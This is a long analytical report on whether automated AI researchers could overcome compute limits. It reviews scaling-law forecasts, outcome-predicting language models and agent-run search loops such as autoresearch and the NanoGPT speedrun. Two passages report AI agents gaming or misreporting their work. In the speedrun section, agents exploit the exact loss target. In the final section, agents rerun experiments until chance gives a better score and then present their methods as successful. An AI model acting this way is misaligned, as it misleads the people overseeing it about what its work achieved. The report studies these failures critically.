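Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, looked in small runs for gains that grow with scale. In their most successful method, training starts with a shallower network, and the developer deepens it partway through by copying its middle layers. They tuned this design and a standard Transformer separately, then trained both at a series of sizes. The multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ operations to 1.55 at 10²⁰.

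They then trained a model with 7.4 billion weights, using eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. According to their curves, the new method's multiplier is 1.8 at that size and would reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. Both numbers also depend on extrapolating the curve for the standard Transformer.

This is about as close as published work comes to the example in the table, though the growth is much slower. A researcher could easily miss such a gain. A simpler change to the Transformer had a multiplier that rose from 1.12 to 1.25 over the same range, but its advantage no longer grew when Chen and colleagues reused the standard Transformer's settings. If automated researchers were plentiful, they could tune every design separately, which should make such discoveries more common.

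### Josephson's argument for large experiments

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, thinks small experiments can't find the most valuable algorithmic advances. His *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) divides advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones do little for small models, or even harm them, but improve large ones. He puts the Transformer and its main derivatives in the compute-dependent group, with multipliers of 10 to 50 or more, and credits the group with perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. Automated researchers would therefore need a great deal of compute to find and check the most important advances, which makes a software intelligence explosion less likely.

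The experiments behind the article give this only modest support. For *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, including Josephson, trained small language models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They tested two advances they had classed as compute-dependent, multi-query attention and sparse attention, which both simplify how a model relates words to one another. From the smaller model to the larger one, the multiplier rose from 0.67 to 0.93 for multi-query attention and from 0.52 to 0.96 for sparse attention, so both became less harmful but neither produced a gain. Three compute-independent advances together had a multiplier of 3.5 on the smaller model and 1.8 on the larger one, so their benefit roughly halved when it should have stayed the same. With only two sizes, it is hard to know whether either trend would continue.

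The historical examples are also weaker than they look. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a finished model is running, and a developer can calculate that saving from the model's dimensions without training anything. For the Transformer, Sanderson and colleagues derive their multiplier of at least 20 from the original translation experiments, the smaller of which took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny amount by today's standards.

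Josephson grants that Davidson has a fair point that progress continued as near-frontier runs became rarer. But he argues that "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal compute-dependent effects without constant frontier runs. This argument explains well why poorer labs fall behind, but it gives much less reason to think that automated researchers at a leading company would get stuck, since such a company could run a great many experiments of that size.

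Forethought argues that gains that grow with scale could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely. With a fixed supply of chips, developers would lose the new methods that become worthwhile each time training runs grow. But far more methods may remain undiscovered at today's scale than at earlier scales, since few researchers have had the compute to look for them. Gains that grow with scale are also easier to notice in larger experiments, where even a clumsy version of a good method can beat a carefully tuned old one.

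### What small models cannot show

Some techniques produce no trend in small models that researchers could extrapolate. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning, for example, until it gets some answers right. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have only a 0.1% chance of producing a success. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training and training on human feedback would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2 (2019), though both probably became very important by the time of GPT-4. Researchers could have had the ideas earlier but needed larger models to find out whether they worked. Giving small models hints can reveal a trend in what they can solve, but a developer would still have to show that this trend also predicts the effect of a new training technique.

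Other problems arise only in large runs. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of model research has been to make large amounts of compute usable, by keeping updates from growing out of control and models from exceeding the chips' memory. A method that prevents such failures does little for a small model that never has them. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

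The best reply is that an experiment of a fixed size becomes more informative as algorithms improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A researcher with that much compute can now study techniques that would have failed on GPT-3. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the smallest model that can learn from reasoning training takes a tenth of the compute to train. Developers can also train small models to imitate large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. A leading company already has large models to imitate, though it would have to check that the imitations respond to new techniques the same way the originals do.

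This reply works for techniques that require a model to have a certain level of ability. It is weaker for failures caused by the number of layers, the number of chips or the length of the run, because a better algorithm does not make a small run resemble a large one in those respects. It also does not help with techniques that need the most capable model available at the time.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

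Ordinary development provides little evidence about whether small-scale results hold at large scale, because developers run large tests mainly on methods that did well in small ones. They see which of those methods fail at large scale, but not which rejected methods would have succeeded. To find out, a developer could use automated researchers to forecast from small runs how much each of several hundred methods would help at large scale, and then test a random sample of the rejected ones at a much larger size.

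Testing 100 rejected methods, each with 1% of the compute of a frontier run, would take the compute of one frontier run, plus some for baselines. If many of the methods had large multipliers, small experiments would be a poor substitute for large ones, and the version of Whitfill and Wu's economic model that counts near-frontier experiments would look more realistic than the version that counts raw compute. If none did, the share of rejected methods with large gains at that size would probably be below 3%. The developer could then try a few at a tenth of frontier size, in case some gains appear only at that larger size.

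Even 3% might be too many, because in Gundlach's reconstruction the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Automated researchers could forecast hundreds of minor improvements correctly and still lose most of the available progress by rejecting one method as important as the Transformer.

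## Language models that predict the results of experiments

Predicting a method's results with scaling laws requires small training runs, but a language model can attempt a prediction from a description of the method alone. If its predictions are right often enough, a developer can skip many experiments that would have failed.

### Predicting which published idea won

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of prediction on ideas from conference papers. Each question described two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and named the benchmarks used to compare them. The predictor had to pick the method that did better on more of the benchmarks.

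A language model extracted the ideas and results from the papers, and people checked the test questions. The team paired two methods only if the same paper compared them, since results from different papers may depend on different settings. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. They took the description of each older method from the paper that introduced it, because authors tend to describe competing methods briefly and perhaps unfairly.

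The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 6,000 of these pairs and gave it summaries of related papers found by an automated search. The fine-tuned model was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning was right on about 52%.

The general-purpose models that Wen and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's o3, did better than random guessing, although the paper describes them as no better. The team asked about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and marked a model wrong if it changed its answer. Under this rule, random guessing would have scored 25%.

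For comparison, 25 researchers predicted the results of 45 pairs in their own areas, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, against 64.4% for the predictor. The best researcher on each topic, picked after the results were known, was right 60% of the time on average. The predictor got only seven more pairs right than the majority vote, which is weak evidence that it beats experts in general.

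To keep the predictor from having access to the answers, the team made sure that at least one idea in every test pair appeared after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search to papers from before that date.

The predictor was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won, which suggests it wasn't just choosing the newer one. That shortcut would often work, because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to an old one. A language model proposed 289 other possible shortcuts, such as favoring the more specialized idea. The predictor's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% on the rest. The predictor may rely on such features somewhat, but they don't explain most of its success.

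The test closest to an automated researcher's situation used 33 unpublished comparisons, each between a new method of prompting language models and a baseline. People proposed about half of the new methods and an AI system proposed the rest. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The predictor was right on 21 of the 33 comparisons, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so it remains doubtful how well the predictor handles ideas that have not been peer reviewed.

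### What a filter saves

Suppose automated researchers propose 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, and a filter passes 77% of the good ideas and 23% of the bad ones. These rates are a reasonable illustration, though accuracy on pairs does not translate directly into them. The developer then tests 7.7 good ideas and 20.7 bad ones, or about 28 experiments. The share of experiments that test a good idea rises from 10% to 27%, but the filter rejects 2.3 good ideas.

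When ideas are easy to generate, the developer can make up for the good ones the filter rejects by asking for more. Of 130 ideas, 13 would be good, and the filter would pass 10 of those along with 27 bad ones. The developer would then find 10 good ideas in 37 runs instead of 100, so in this case labor replaces compute.

In general, if a share *p* of ideas are good and the filter passes a fraction *t* of the good ideas and *f* of the bad ones, then

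yield = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

With *t* at 0.77 and *f* at 0.23, this gives:

| Share of ideas that are good | Yield with the filter | Runs per good idea without the filter | Runs per good idea with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 27% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 3.3% | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 1,000 | 299 |

As good ideas become rarer, the filter cuts the runs per good idea by a larger factor, but that factor can never exceed *t* ÷ *f*, or about 3.3. If only 1% of ideas are good, the developer still runs 30 failed experiments for each success. To bring the yield back up to 28%, the filter would have to pass only 2% of bad ideas while still passing 77% of good ones.

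The calculation also treats all good ideas as equally valuable. Suppose instead that one of the ten is worth as much as the other nine combined, but is so unusual that the filter passes it only 23% of the time, the same rate as for bad ideas. The filter still finds about seven good ideas on average, but keeps only half of their total value. If the unusual idea is worth ten times as much as the others combined, the filter keeps 28% of the value using 28% of the runs, which is no better than choosing experiments at random. Proposing more ordinary ideas would not make up for losing it.

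*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether large effects are harder to predict. Five recent models predicted how 288 ideas, all proposed by language models, would change the scores of programs for eight small machine-learning competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in outcomes.

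All five models underestimated large changes. When a change was twice the typical size, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 times the typical size. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would also underestimate the largest changes, so this alone does not show a blind spot for the best ideas. The same figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the real change was on average about 80% as large (0.49 ÷ 0.61, where 0.61 is the slope of its predictions against the outcomes). The models were also better at predicting the direction of larger changes. Large changes were therefore not especially hard to predict on these tasks, though the ideas were mostly variations on familiar techniques.

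Choosing the best of several good ideas is harder for language models than rejecting bad ones. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) used language models to compare pairs of proposed changes to machine-learning code. When only one change had helped, the models picked it 79.5% of the time. When both had helped, they picked the bigger improvement only 67.4% of the time. Both figures exclude pairs for which a model gave a different answer when the order was reversed.

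### Predictors inside research agents

In a typical research agent, a language model writes a program to train a small model, runs the program, reads the score and tries to improve it. Adding a model that predicts the score lets the agent write several versions of the program at each step and run only the most promising.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could help an AI agent choose which experiments to run. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs and the language model chose one to run. The agent attempted 20 machine-learning tasks ten times each, with 24 hours on one chip per attempt. The language model's choices raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 is the best published result, and the agent needed only 14.9 hours to match the score it had previously reached in 24.

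A second version could run five-minute pilot experiments before choosing. It started slowly because the pilots used up the agent's time, but it finished at 0.729. On a separate set of paired programs, models that only reasoned about the code picked the better one 65% to 69% of the time. Five-minute pilots raised this to 78.5%, and four-hour pilots raised it to 84%.

Foster and colleagues also measured how much a perfect choice of candidate would help. At each step, they ran all 15 candidates, kept the one with the best validation score, and counted only that one's running time. This unrealistic agent reached a final score of 0.748, only 0.064 higher than the ordinary one. Most of the remaining gap between the agent and the best published results must therefore have had another cause, such as the quality of the candidates.

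Researchers have reported savings from several other systems. The largest is in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where an agent matched the peak result of an ordinary agent in about a sixth of the time, though on only five tasks with three runs each. Its predictor chose the better of two programs 61.5% of the time and the best of five only 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The usual check, which is to run both programs and compare their scores on held-back training data, identified the better one on the final test only 72.2% of the time.

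Ji and Ding's agent reached the ordinary agent's final result with 46% fewer experiments on an image-classification task and 37% fewer on a forecasting task. In a third test, on training a small language model, proposing several ideas and running the first did no better than proposing one. Letting a judge choose among the ideas raised the average improvement from 7.1% to 8.4%, and showing the judge the outcomes of similar past attempts raised it to 10.7%.

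*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on about 500,000 past runs to predict everything a program would print, including error messages. An agent skipped runs when the model was confident about the result, which cut running time by 30–40% without a clear loss in quality. Some of the benefit came from avoiding broken programs, since 59% of the programs in the training data had crashed or run out of time. An agent that wrote better code would benefit less.

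Language models can also predict the rest of a run that has already started, as curve-fitting methods do. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first 20% of real training runs along with their settings, descriptions and code. In replays of groups of main-phase training runs, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run in each group to finish. On average, the chosen run ended close to the best result in its group. Matching this by continuing the runs that were ahead at that point would have taken 1.5 to 1.7 times as much compute. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices were no better than keeping the current leaders, and no method reliably predicted that a run would fail.

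Apart from the sixfold result, these systems saved roughly 30% to 46% of the experiments, running time or training compute, equivalent to having about 1.4 to 1.9 times as many chips. Most of the comparisons leave out the compute used to make the predictions, but Foster and colleagues found that this took only 40 minutes in a 24-hour run.

### Unfamiliar tasks and new kinds of ideas

An automated researcher would need predictions about ideas that differ from past ones, but models tend to be less accurate on less familiar problems. Ko and colleagues' model correctly predicted the output of 77.9% of new programs for tasks it had trained on, and 53.3% for three tasks left out of its training. Even on those three, it was more accurate than much larger models without the training.

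Progress on a single task can have a similar effect. In the logs that Ji and Ding studied, 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. The judges' accuracy fell from 82.8% at the start to 56.9% once three or more improvements were in place, even though they gave verdicts more often. A filter that passed 57% of good ideas and 43% of bad ones would raise the share of good ideas from 10% to only 13%.

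Showing the judges a few similar past attempts and their outcomes brought late accuracy back to 83.5%. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit with 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 chip-hours. They scored how well the predicted ranking of untested changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Records from the same research setup raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five kinds of language model, records from other setups raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

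In one setup, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the weakest model with records of past experiments beat the strongest model without them. More reasoning did not make up for missing records. This supports the view that a company with plentiful labor could learn much more from its old experiments. The need for records also gives an advantage to developers that already have large archives, since each record took an average of 65 chip-hours to produce.

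Old results can mislead when the setup changes. In one test, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve a model in a setup called Nanochat, because most similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. A language model that had seen no records of past results predicted almost exactly how much worse, presumably because it could take the existing optimizer into account.

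Truly new methods are a harder test for a predictor. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, some with a change that stopped part of the model from learning after a certain point, to see whether a language model could predict the change's effect before it showed up in the training curves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end better in all 36 pairs, but every pair tested the same change, so this is closer to one correct prediction than to 36. The effect of stopping part of a model from learning is also easier to guess than the effect of a new design. None of these studies tested a predictor on an idea as far from existing practice as the Transformer was in 2017.

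Errors would matter less if a model's confidence indicated which predictions were likely to be wrong, because the developer could run experiments in just those cases. In the studies by Zheng and colleagues and Ko and colleagues, accuracy rose with confidence. But *SciPredict* (2026), which tested models on 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, found that they were right about 20% of the time regardless of their confidence. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. A model's confidence may therefore be a much worse guide to its accuracy in a new area than on familiar machine-learning tasks.

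### Why prediction still needs experiments

A predictor that chooses among many ideas tends to choose the ones it overrates. If 10,000 ideas are equally good but the predictions contain random errors, the top-rated idea is the one with the largest error in its favor. Running the experiment reveals the mistake. The problem gets worse if developers train an agent to propose ideas that the predictor rates highly, because the agent can learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

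Two recent systems use real experiments to keep a model's predictions accurate as the research agent's proposals change. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) reports that training research agents was three to four times as fast with predicted results in place of real ones, but the method needed corrections for the predictor's bias and noise. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes running a few of the top-rated proposals and adding their real outcomes to the predictor's records.

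Prediction is also least useful for the most expensive experiments. The agents in these studies worked on programs that train in minutes or hours, and Wang and colleagues' tests of the main training phase used models with fewer than 200 million weights. A predictor that learns from records of these small experiments may therefore reject methods that help only at larger scale, and records of near-frontier experiments are scarce.

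Suppose a developer spends half of its experiment compute on screening ideas in small runs and half on large tests. If a filter cuts the compute used for screening to 37% of what it was, as in the example with 130 ideas, total experiment compute falls by about a third. The developer could use the freed compute for more large tests, but each of those tests would take as long as before.

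## Automated search over training settings and architectures

A developer can make experiments short enough for a program to run hundreds overnight, instead of predicting their results. Researchers did this long before language models could write code.

### Search before language models

In random search, a program picks hyperparameters at random from ranges that a person has set, trains a model with each combination, and keeps the best one. The chance that at least one of *n* combinations falls in the best 5% is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 95% for 60 combinations, however many hyperparameters there are. No run depends on another's result, so a developer with 60 chips could do all 60 at once.

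Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. A statistical model predicts the score of each untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is, and the program tries a combination that looks promising or very uncertain. This usually takes fewer runs than random search, but each choice depends on the results before it, so the critical path is longer.

Neural architecture search applies the same idea to a network's design, such as which operations it uses and how they connect. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for another. Their search trained 12,800 small image classifiers, 800 at a time. Later methods needed far less computation because candidate designs shared trained weights. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did about as well as leading methods. People had limited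 the options to designs that resembled successful ones, so even a random choice was usually decent. This also meant that no search could find a design outside those options.

A language model can rewrite the training program, so it does not need a list of options to choose from. It can also draw on published research, read error messages and fix its own bugs.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small program that uses a language model to run this kind of search. It has three main files. The first contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The second contains the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent may not change. The third is a page of plain-text instructions that a person writes.

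The agent edits the training file and trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one chip. It keeps the edit if the score improves, restores the previous version if not, and then tries another edit. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

The score is bits per byte, a form of loss that measures how well the model predicts each byte of text instead of each word, so scores remain comparable when an edit changes how the model splits text into words. The fixed time limit also makes very different edits comparable, because a larger model and a new learning rate each get the same five minutes. The drawback is that the agent finds the best program for a five-minute run on that particular chip.

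Karpathy's best-known result came from a private version. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut a larger model's training time by 11%. The agent averaged about one experiment every four minutes, so the private version cannot have followed the public one exactly.

The larger model belongs to nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training small chatbots. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that beats GPT-2 on a set of 22 evaluations. The changes the agent found on a 12-layer model reduced the time for a 24-layer model from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Five repeat runs scored well above the GPT-2 threshold on average, so the result was not just luck. But Karpathy tested the 20 changes together, so it is unclear how many would help the larger model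 on their own.

Six days earlier, nanochat's training time had fallen by about 27%, mainly because of a new dataset that a contributor had recommended. An agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made that improvement, because it isn't allowed to change the data.

### Agents against older search methods

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the field that includes the older search methods. He replied that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code and learn from past experiments.

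In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on 14 settings from Karpathy's training program. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one chip, repeated three times. The starting score was about 0.991 bits per byte.

| Search method | What it could change | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
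| Small language model choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.990 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.987 |
| Small language model editing code | Whole training file | 0.981 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | Whole training file | 0.977 |
| Bayesian optimization (TPE) | 14 settings | 0.977 |
| Classical search with advice from Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.974 |

The small language model did worse than random search when it could only choose settings, because it stayed too close to its starting point. Opus 4.6, which could edit the code, roughly matched the best classical method. The gap between them was about a tenth of the variation between repeated runs, so Ferreira and colleagues' statement that the agent "still falls short" is too strong. The best method combined a classical program with a language model, which replaced the program's suggestion about 30% of the time.

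The older methods do much worse when the goal calls for a new design. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge et al., 2026) set nine goals on the same kind of training program, such as finding the smallest model that stays below a fixed loss. Each search could use 100 experiments of up to ten minutes each. The Bayesian method from the table came last overall. It cut the model from 50 million weights to 26 million, while agents using Claude Opus 5 reached 13 to 18 million. It cut the memory each user's request takes up by about half, while the agents cut it by at least 98%. Several agents had found ways to reuse the same layer or store less of the earlier text, which are changes that no choice of learning rate can make.

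Systems with more elaborate organization did not always do better. A simple loop that tried one edit at a time, much like Karpathy's, came second with both language models tested. It beat several systems that used teams of agents or evolving populations of programs.

### Many chips at once

With one chip, the agent spends about a minute thinking and five minutes waiting. The makers of SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on cloud computers, gave an agent 16 chips for eight hours. It submitted about 910 experiments, of which roughly 700 gave valid results, and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974.

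With the extra chips, the agent launched 10 to 13 experiments together, often covering every combination of two settings, instead of making one change and checking the result. This can reveal changes that help only in combination, which one-at-a-time search tends to miss. The agent also tested six model widths in a single five-minute wave, which would have taken half an hour on one chip. SkyPilot puts the overall speedup at ninefold, but the comparison is with a simulated one-chip search.

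Returns still diminished with more runs. The first 200 or so experiments lowered the score by 0.022, the next 220 lowered it by 0.004, and the last 210 barely changed it. Some of the later progress may not be real, because three of the chips were a faster model that ran about 9% more training steps in five minutes. The same program scored about 0.005 better on those chips, which is more than the total gain after experiment 420.

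The session cost about $9 in language-model time and $260 in chip time. In loops like this one, labor is already so cheap that nearly all the money goes to experiments. Modal, which rents out cloud chips, reported a similar session on a different small-model contest, with 113 experiments in 15 hours on an average of 16 chips.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most of these searches started from programs that few people had tried to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have been improving its program since May 2024. Contestants compete to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss in the least time, using eight H100 chips.

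METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (April 2026) examined the contest's first 77 records, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. With help from an AI coding agent, METR rated each idea as "shallow" (such as adjusting a setting), "moderate", "deep" or "breakthrough". It also recorded whether contestants had invented the idea, adapted it or imported it unchanged.

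Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a 21-fold speedup, and deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5. Grouped by origin, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6. Early contestants mostly caught up with published research, but a third of the records after the first 20 were inventions. METR names only one breakthrough, Muon, which was the third record and was later used by developers in far larger models.

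Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of them deep, though one agent noticed that the program was silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR found these records similar to typical human records from the same period. Nobody has published how many attempts the agents needed or how much people guided them.

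METR ran its own agents on the speedrun in July 2026 to get better evidence. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 for language-model and chip time, and started them from record 78. METR found that Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models' apparent gains were noise that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

Human labor cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement to the program. On that estimate, Opus 4.8 was better value than people up to a budget of $3,300, and worse beyond it. The break-even budget depends heavily on the labor estimate, and falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 per 1%.

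Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR's setup kept 32 chips available at all times. By contrast, the two human contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have rejected some for exploiting the exact loss target, such as one that stopped training part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of the target.

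Larger budgets and newer models have produced bigger gains. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, had two agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents used about 14,000 chip-hours for some 10,000 runs. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But the agents relied on ideas that people had recently posted, and when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they could not improve on the baseline.

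Some promising ideas may have failed because of careless testing. The agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without first tuning the learning rate, or stopped a run before the learning rate had decayed. Plentiful labor would fix this only if the agents used it to test each idea properly.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* later tested 18 models without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the step count from 3,290 to 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, which by then was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8%. No model produced a fundamentally new method, and the models could still draw on anything they had learned about the contest in training.

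Most of the models proposed similar ideas, but the best ones were better at experimenting. They repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered that starting two programs from the same random numbers removed most of the noise from a comparison, which let it detect smaller improvements with the same compute. Some models tested an idea in a small simulation before using chip time on a training run. In these cases labor made experiments more informative, as the redesign view predicts, though only for runs that already took little compute.

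### ASI-ARCH and the search for new designs

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) applied automated search to a more open problem. A standard Transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the earlier words. There are many ways to update and read that summary, and the paper's system, ASI-ARCH, searched for better ones.

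In ASI-ARCH, one language model proposes a design and writes the code, drawing on past results and notes from about 100 papers. Other models check that the idea is new and the code is sound before training begins. The system trains the design, fixes crashes, and stores an analysis of the result for later proposals. Each design's score combines its loss, benchmark results, and a language model's rating of its quality.

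The search tested 1,773 designs on models with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of them beat an existing design called DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of the designs with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five designs with 1.3 billion weights. The best of the five averaged 52.0% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human design. The full project took about 20,000 chip-hours.

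The gain is small enough that chance could explain much of it. In the same comparison, a later version of DeltaNet scored 0.6 points below the original, mostly because it did much worse on a single benchmark. The comparison also used the same amount of training text for every design, although the new designs processed 18–32% less text per second in training than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. In the same training time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21–48% more text, which might have erased the gain.

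Xu and colleagues also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and conclude that more compute reliably leads to more discoveries. But the count would also grow this way if each experiment had a constant chance of beating a fixed standard, even if the designs never got better. The average loss and benchmark scores of the top 50 designs are more informative, and these did keep improving.

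ASI-ARCH mostly recombined known ideas. In its top 105 designs, a language model attributed 49% of the components to the human literature, 45% to the system's own experiments and 7% to original thinking. These labels are rough, but they fit what Prime Intellect saw in the speedrun.

### From minutes to weeks

These loops work well because each experiment is short and the agent can judge its success by a single number. If each of Karpathy's 700 experiments took three weeks, running them one after another would take 40 years, and running them all at once would require 700 times the chips. Karpathy proposes that leading developers let agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on increasingly large ones, but developers would still have to run the large tests.

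Several results suggest that ideas found in small experiments can still work at somewhat larger scales. Karpathy's changes worked with twice as many layers. Chen and colleagues had an agent combine ideas from ten-minute searches, then trained the resulting model for an hour. Its loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program at equal compute, though nobody had tuned the original for the longer run. ASI-ARCH's final tests used roughly 1,000 times as much compute as its first ones, but the benefit of its architectures is in doubt. Muon, which a person invented, has made the largest jump in scale.

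All the automated results still come from training runs that are tiny by industry standards. The 24-layer nanochat model took about 14 chip-hours to train. On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 took at least 86 million chip-hours, or about six million times as many.

Even a small change in the number of training steps can change which setting wins. In SkyPilot's experiment, one learning-rate setting sometimes won on the slower chips but consistently lost on the faster ones, where runs completed 9% more steps. Models with ten or more layers also failed, partly because they could not learn enough in five minutes. Like early stopping, five-minute runs tend to eliminate methods that start slowly.

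Noise is another obstacle because it can hide small gains. Most of the remaining improvements in the speedrun are so small that Prime Intellect accepted a new record only after eight repeat runs. A developer cannot repeat a three-month training run eight times to check whether a 1% gain is real.

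## Tests of AI agents on whole research problems

Loops like Karpathy's autoresearch start with a working training program and one number to improve. To redesign research around scarce compute, an automated researcher would also have to decide which questions are worth an experiment, find the experiment that could answer each one with the least compute, and notice when a line of work has failed. In 2026, several groups tested agents on work closer to this by giving them an open problem and a budget.

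An agent can fail to solve a whole research problem because it has no good idea, carries out a good idea badly, or runs out of compute. A tester can distinguish these causes by changing one thing, such as giving the agent a good idea or more compute, and checking whether the result improves.

### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and they worked without internet access. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, enough for 36,000 of autoresearch's five-minute runs, and did everything from proposing ideas to deciding when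 to stop.

The result is a share of SDPO's gain over a strong existing baseline:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Sol's reached 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared Sol's method with SDPO at similar elapsed times, so that the slower method had completed fewer training steps, the share fell to 15%. The lower figure also counts only the part of Sol's method that the task allowed, so slower training may not explain the whole drop.

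The time adjustment matters a lot if compute is scarce, because a method that improves a model but doubles the length of every run worsens the bottleneck for all the experiments that use it.

Both agents repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up their methods as if the methods had worked. The repeated runs also suggest that compute was not the agents' bottleneck. An agent with good ideas and too little compute would have used those runs to test its ideas.

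Newer models provided a rough test of whether a lack of ideas was the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished the write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra built its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO and got the highest score of any model, though still below the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

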